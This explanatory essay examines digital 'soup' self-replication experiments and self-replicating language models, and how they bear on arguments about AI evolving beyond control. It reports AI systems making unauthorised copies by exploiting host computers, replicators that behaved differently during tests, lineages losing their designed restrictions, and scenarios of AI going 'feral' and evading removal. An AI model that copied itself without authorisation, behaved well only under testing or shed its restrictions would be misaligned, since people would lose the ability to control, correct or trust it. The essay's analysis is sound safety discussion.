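| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

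A program gains more by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that both steal end up with less than two that do not. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers use "cooperative" narrowly, to describe a program that does not steal while replicating. Cooperative programs still overwrite their partners.

Jha and colleagues found that stealing stayed at low levels, although standard models predict that it should win when partners meet at random and remember nothing. In further runs, they made STEAL easier to evolve and tested 24 combinations of efficiency and theft size ten times each. The average share of stealing programs in the population ranged from 17% to 21% across efficiencies and from 8% to 31% across theft sizes. Raising the efficiency from 25% to 95% had no clear effect, so wasteful theft alone doesn't explain why stealing remained a minority strategy.

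The researchers' explanation is that heavy stealing leaves too little energy to finish a copy. If a program steals δ units at each of the L steps of copying, each step costs the pair 1 + (1 − α)δ units, where α is the efficiency. With ε units of new energy per program and no savings, the pair runs out before the copy is complete if

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ).

With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, the limit is a theft of about 17 units per step. A test without mutation fits this figure. The researchers put working replicators and STEAL instructions into a random soup, each at 1% frequency, and found much less stealing at a theft size of 32 than at 16. Stealing programs stayed below 20% of the population.

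Starvation is probably only part of the explanation, because the larger set of runs fits it less well. Stealing programs averaged 30% of the population when thefts took 64 units and 11% when they took 4, even though 64 is far above the limit at most of the efficiencies tested. The formula also leaves out the fact that programs can save energy.

Jha and colleagues therefore built a simpler model with 1,000 agents that always cooperated or always defected. When the agents' energy after an encounter decided which one replicated, defectors took over, because the energy they had just gained helped them replicate. When energy before the encounter decided, cooperators took over. When the timing could also evolve, cooperators won if mutual defection reduced total energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share even if it increased total energy.

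The outcome in the Z80 soup also depends on its rules. In one variant, the program with more energy always ran first, and programs could also give energy away. With thefts fixed at 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population under one version of the energy accounting. Low levels of stealing therefore result from particular rules, and the experiments do not establish a general tendency towards cooperation.

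Location mattered most when the energy supply was unequal. With equal supplies, stealing stayed low both in mixed populations and on a grid, though the grid produced more structured replicators. With unequal supplies, mixed populations remained simple and poor in energy, while on the grid, efficient replicators arose in rich areas and later spread into poorer ones.

The researchers also gave programs energy for doing arithmetic. A program could add a constant to its own input for a safe reward, or add its partner's input to its own, which rewarded both programs but left it open to exploitation. Programs came to favour the joint task, and did so more often on a grid. When programs could no longer read their partner's input directly and had to find a way to communicate it, success on the joint task collapsed.

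### How far complexity has grown

Selection in these soups favours the programs that leave more working copies, and these need not be complicated. "Computational Life" (2024) reports that in several languages, replicators tended to become shorter when nothing else favoured length. LDIR replicators also have shorter copying code than Load–Push replicators, because the processor does more of the copying. This supports Cotler and colleagues' point that much of the copying machinery belongs to the simulated world.

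The most elaborate programs arose where experimenters rewarded calculation. When Cicala and colleagues doubled the number of niches to 64 and added harder polynomials, one 32-byte program computed n⁶ + n² + n modulo 256 as well as copying itself. It did not calculate each power separately. It used the nested form

n(1 + n(1 + n⁴)),

which needs only one running total. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the program multiplied by repeated addition, in five passes. It also used bytes of its own copy in the partner's tape as addresses that told the processor where to continue. Changing a single byte turned it into a program for a polynomial of degree 14.

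This is a lot to fit into 32 bytes, but the tape cannot grow. *Computational Life* pointed out in 2024 that programs in bff have no easy way to join into longer ones that stay together, whereas organisms can accumulate longer genetic sequences. Most artificial-life experiments its authors knew of had eventually stopped producing greater complexity, and they did not know whether theirs would too. Cicala and colleagues identify two obstacles in their own system: the tape has a fixed length, and programs have no way to solve a task together. The joint task in *Tapes Together Strong* removes the second obstacle only in a very simple case, adding two numbers.

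## What the experiment can and cannot say about AI

People who treat the experiment as a precedent for AI argue that self-replicating AI could arise without anyone intending it, and that selection would then favour whichever systems copied themselves best.

The experiment supports the first claim only for bff and a few other simple languages. SUBLEQ soups never produced a replicator, and the 2026 finding that tuned random mutation works as well as interaction in bff weakens the argument that interacting programs tend to produce replicators in general. Whether replicators appear depends on how common they are among the programs a system is likely to generate, and on how many programs it generates. The experiments estimate both for bff, but those estimates don't apply to AI systems.

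The second claim has broader support because it holds wherever there is variation, inheritance and unequal copying. In the soups, replicators that could overwrite zeros outlasted those that could not, although the experiment was not designed to favor this ability. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika explain the general point in terms of stability, since something that reproduces will still be around later, while inanimate things degrade. In several of the soups, shorter code helped replicators spread, but the general point doesn't tell us which traits would help an AI system do so.

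### The exchange between Labenz, Randazzo and Versari

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, discussed *Computational Life* with two of its authors, Ettore Randazzo and Luca Versari, in a 2024 interview. He said that if random code could produce digital life, he had to expect "the optimization power of the economy as a whole" to produce self-replicating AI. He was thinking mainly of open models such as Llama 3, which anyone can download and modify. These models have far more computing space available than a soup does, and an intelligence that bff programs lack.

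Randazzo and Versari doubted that the result applied to large models. In the run they showed, replicators appeared after the simulation had run about 3 million pairs of programs and executed 50 billion instructions. Language models are much slower. When Labenz asked about adding a language model to the soup, they said a million iterations might take half the computers on the planet.

The guests also pointed out that any program in the soup can overwrite any other, whereas real computers restrict access. They said that if a model could take over any machine, computer security would have failed completely and human attackers could do the same, and they would worry about the attackers first. Labenz replied that security was already poor and that hackers had broken into the White House and Congress. The guests partly agreed, and said this was why they were not confident that a model would never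 take over machines this way.

Their third reason was that artificial-life systems tend to plateau. Before "ringing alarm bells", they wanted much stronger evidence that copying a language model many times with variation could lead to high intelligence. Labenz answered that engineers had already built the intelligence, so it would not have to evolve. He added that a capable system might not need millions of attempts, just as people would not settle another planet by trying things at random.

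This is a good reply to the point about plateaus, since a limit on what evolution can build from random bytes doesn't limit what a trained model can already do. But it supports the argument from precedent less, because a model that works out how to copy itself is not repeating what happened in the soup. The experiment becomes less relevant the more the model's intelligence explains the outcome.

Randazzo and Versari were more concerned about what happens after copying begins. Perfect copies produce nothing new, but a series of imperfect ones could move a model further and further from its original purpose and restrictions. They stressed that AI risk was not their field. Labenz speculated that an ecology of AI systems might be safer than an empty environment in which one powerful system suddenly appears, because ecosystems contain many buffers.

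### Agüera y Arcas on mergers and mutual dependence

Agüera y Arcas places AI in a longer history. He and James Manyika, another Google executive, use the soup in their essay as an example of life emerging from randomness. They describe how existing parts or organisms repeatedly combined into larger ones. Chemical cycles joined with fatty membranes to form cells, simple cells combined into complex ones, and complex cells formed multicellular organisms. At each stage, formerly independent things came to depend on one another.

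In a 2025 talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he called symbiogenesis the creative engine of evolution. He said that when two computers begin to cooperate, they become one parallel computer, and that repeated mergers produce the massively parallel computation found in brains. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, which announces a talk on his book, describes advanced technologies such as AI as stages in the same process, "computational symbiogenesis".

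On this view, AI looks more like another part of a larger whole that already includes people and their machines than like a rival species. But bff is weak evidence for this view, since the 2026 experiments showed that its replicators don't depend on long chains of mergers. The replicators also overwrite the programs they meet instead of becoming their partners. The case for mergers in biology rests on other evidence, and whether AI will follow the same pattern is a separate question.

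### How closely AI systems resemble the soup

The number of interactions is a weaker objection than it seemed in 2024. If one exchange between two AI agents took a minute, 3 million exchanges would take nearly six years one after another, but only about two days with a thousand pairs running at once. It is much harder to say how many exchanges would be enough, because AI agents don't generate actions by changing random bytes, so the figures from the soups are not useful estimates.

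Unprotected memory is a more important difference. Cotler and colleagues show how much it can matter with a mathematical model in which several machines move along a row of cells, reading and writing. Each machine marks the cells it leaves and halts if it reaches cells marked by another. The system can carry out any computation a computer can, yet the researchers prove that no active pattern in it can multiply without limit. The ability to compute is therefore not enough for self-replication, because information must also be able to pass into occupied territory.

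However, the barriers in real computers sometimes fail, unlike theirs. In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reported in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. This weakens the reassurance that Randazzo and Versari drew from computer security, though the systems they described were trained models with abilities that no program in the soup had.

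Bff has an instruction that copies one byte, while an ordinary computer can copy a whole file with a single command. A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, so an AI agent with access to the file of weights would not have to discover a copying loop. It would still need a second machine to run the copy, whereas the experiment runs every tape in the soup without the program having to arrange it.

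Another objection is that the environment does most of the constructing. The bff interpreter executes the instructions, and an AI model also depends on chips, electricity and software that it did not make. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) replies that no known organism is self-sufficient either. Humans need a mate, as well as amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and viruses use a host's entire metabolism and copying machinery. As another example, Hintze cites the 2024 experiment, whose replicators rely on an interpreter.

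The reply is convincing about evolution, but the dependence still matters for control. People can switch off the machines a model runs on if they know where it is running and can reach them.

### Language models that replicate

Hintze tested whether language models could replicate and evolve, and found that this depends on how they copy themselves. Copying the file of weights takes little compute and is exact. If several different models copied themselves this way, the best copier could still become the most common, but evolution would soon stop because no new variants would appear.

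Most of the experiments therefore used another method, in which the inherited material is the text of a program. The program trains a new model to write out that same text. A sandbox, which Hintze calls the box, runs the program and then prompts the trained model for the next text. The model samples each character from a probability distribution, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

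The first such text was 1,791 bytes long and trained a model with about 1.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring texts in each. In each generation, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and none of the altered copies worked. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless change in one comment passed to all 20 children of the altered model and to all 20 offspring of one of those children, so the variation was heritable.

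#### Selection for better copying

To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze began with a poor one, which copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. It had settings, such as the size of the model and how fast it learned, that mutations could change without breaking the program. Each of the 100 models in the population had the same computing budget, B. If its own training cost C and each offspring cost R, a working model could produce

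(B − C) / R

offspring, rounded down. The budget was 40 trillion arithmetic operations and an offspring cost 1 trillion. The original replicator needed 15.6 trillion for its training, so it could produce 24 offspring. The box drew the next generation at random from all the offspring and never scored their quality.

After 16 generations, the average rate of exact copying had risen to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one that made the model wider and one that made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had both. The population had nearly failed earlier, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3.

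In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by how little compute they used for training, without requiring that their offspring work. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. The experimenter's scoring rule caused this failure. When a population has to replicate on its own, a variant whose offspring don't work cannot spread for long.

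#### Adaptation and drift

Hintze also gave a lineage the simple task of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The instructions for the task were part of the inherited text, and the program varied them by design. At each step, Hintze kept a working descendant that did well. The lineage at first scored no better than chance and reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. It adapted about as fast as the same task instructions did when an ordinary program mutated them.

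The parts of the text that did not affect selection decayed. In another lineage, the inherited text contained 100 facts, and the first model could answer questions about all of them, but its answers had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. This is a small example of the process that worried Randazzo and Versari, in which a lineage keeps copying itself successfully while losing properties that its designer gave it. Whether a safety restriction would decay in the same way depends on whether it helps copying, hinders it or has no effect on it.

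#### Direct changes to the weights

A model could also avoid retraining by copying its weights and changing some at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. On the block-catching task, the average score rose from 50% to only 57–60%. Mutations broke the copying code faster than selection could remove them, and most populations at the highest rate died out.

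Twelve of the populations at that rate survived because a change turned the line that mutated the weights into a comment. The models then made perfect copies and stopped evolving. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out. Selection had favoured safer copying, which prevented any later adaptation. This gives some reason to doubt that AI systems able to choose their own mutation rate would keep evolving.

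Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, had already evolved 1,000 neural networks that copied their own inherited material while performing a classification task. Each network's performance on the task determined how many offspring it had. Over 6,000 generations, the networks adapted and their mutation rate evolved. So the second claim in the argument from precedent holds for at least some neural networks.

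#### The cost for a larger model

None of this is practical yet for a capable model. Hintze trained a new model on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. After 2 billion tokens, or pieces of text, the child wrote the replication program almost perfectly, but on standard benchmarks it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. The training took about two days on a rented H200 processor. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on five times as much text each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

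Larger models were more likely to write a working replicator. Given a description of the box, five of nine flagship models wrote a program whose offspring also replicated. Two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters did so, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally did. Each model had up to five attempts in one conversation and received an error report after each failure. Labenz was therefore right that a capable system needs far fewer attempts than a random soup.

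But these models were asked for a replicator, and an AI coding agent wrote the ancestors used in the main experiments. Hintze leaves open how a replicator could arise without a designer. The results support the claim about selection but provide no evidence for the claim about spontaneous origins. Hintze also did not test having a model copy its weights and then train the copy further on inherited text that can change, which might allow variation with little computation.

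### Breeding or wild evolution

The argument that selection could make AI dangerous is older than the bff experiment. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made it in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. AI systems differ from one another, some are more successful than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones, which meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expected advanced AI to become selfish and seek dominance, because selection tends to produce selfish creatures and the conditions that favour altruism are unlikely to hold between humans and much more capable machines.

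The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian case, offspring inherit small, undirected changes from a few parents. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once and choose changes because they expect them to work. This resembles the breeding of domestic animals, in which people can select for docility. Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision, or "going feral", could be a grave danger.

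In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They doubt that breeding is as safe as it sounds. Farmers select cattle for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may affect control. With open models, many users can also copy and modify a system, and some will select for engagement, evasion of filters or offensive capability.

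In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry answered that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, as medieval farmers were without a central breeding programme. A system that criminals select for attacking computers may do harm, but the harm comes from the criminals' aims. He also pointed out that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them harder to control.

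The chess example is limited because a chess program only chooses moves. An agent that can write code and use other computers has many more ways to affect whether people can stop it. Boudry's point about breeders is stronger, but it depends on humans continuing to decide which systems are copied. He thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. Attempts to remove it would then select for variants that survive, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, and doubts that it would end in human extinction.

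In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. His example shows that breeding can succeed without that knowledge, but dogs had no way to behave well only when a breeder was testing them. Selection alone can produce a simple version of this test-specific behaviour, as it did in the problem-solving replicators that skipped their copying code during the test.

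Because those replicators copied themselves, their early forms displaced good problem-solvers despite the reward for solving problems. A developer who tests AI systems and copies the best therefore has much more control than one who rewards good behaviour while the systems copy themselves.

The original bff experiment plays little part in this dispute. Hendrycks wrote before it appeared, Boudry's example of unsupervised digital evolution is Tierra, and the July reply doesn't cite it among its eight references. Hintze cites it to show that replicators depend on their environment, not to predict that AI will begin to replicate. Both sides accept that uncontrolled selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close current development is to allowing it. The experiment can't settle that, because every program in its soup could copy itself freely from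 the start. Boudry nevertheless supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.
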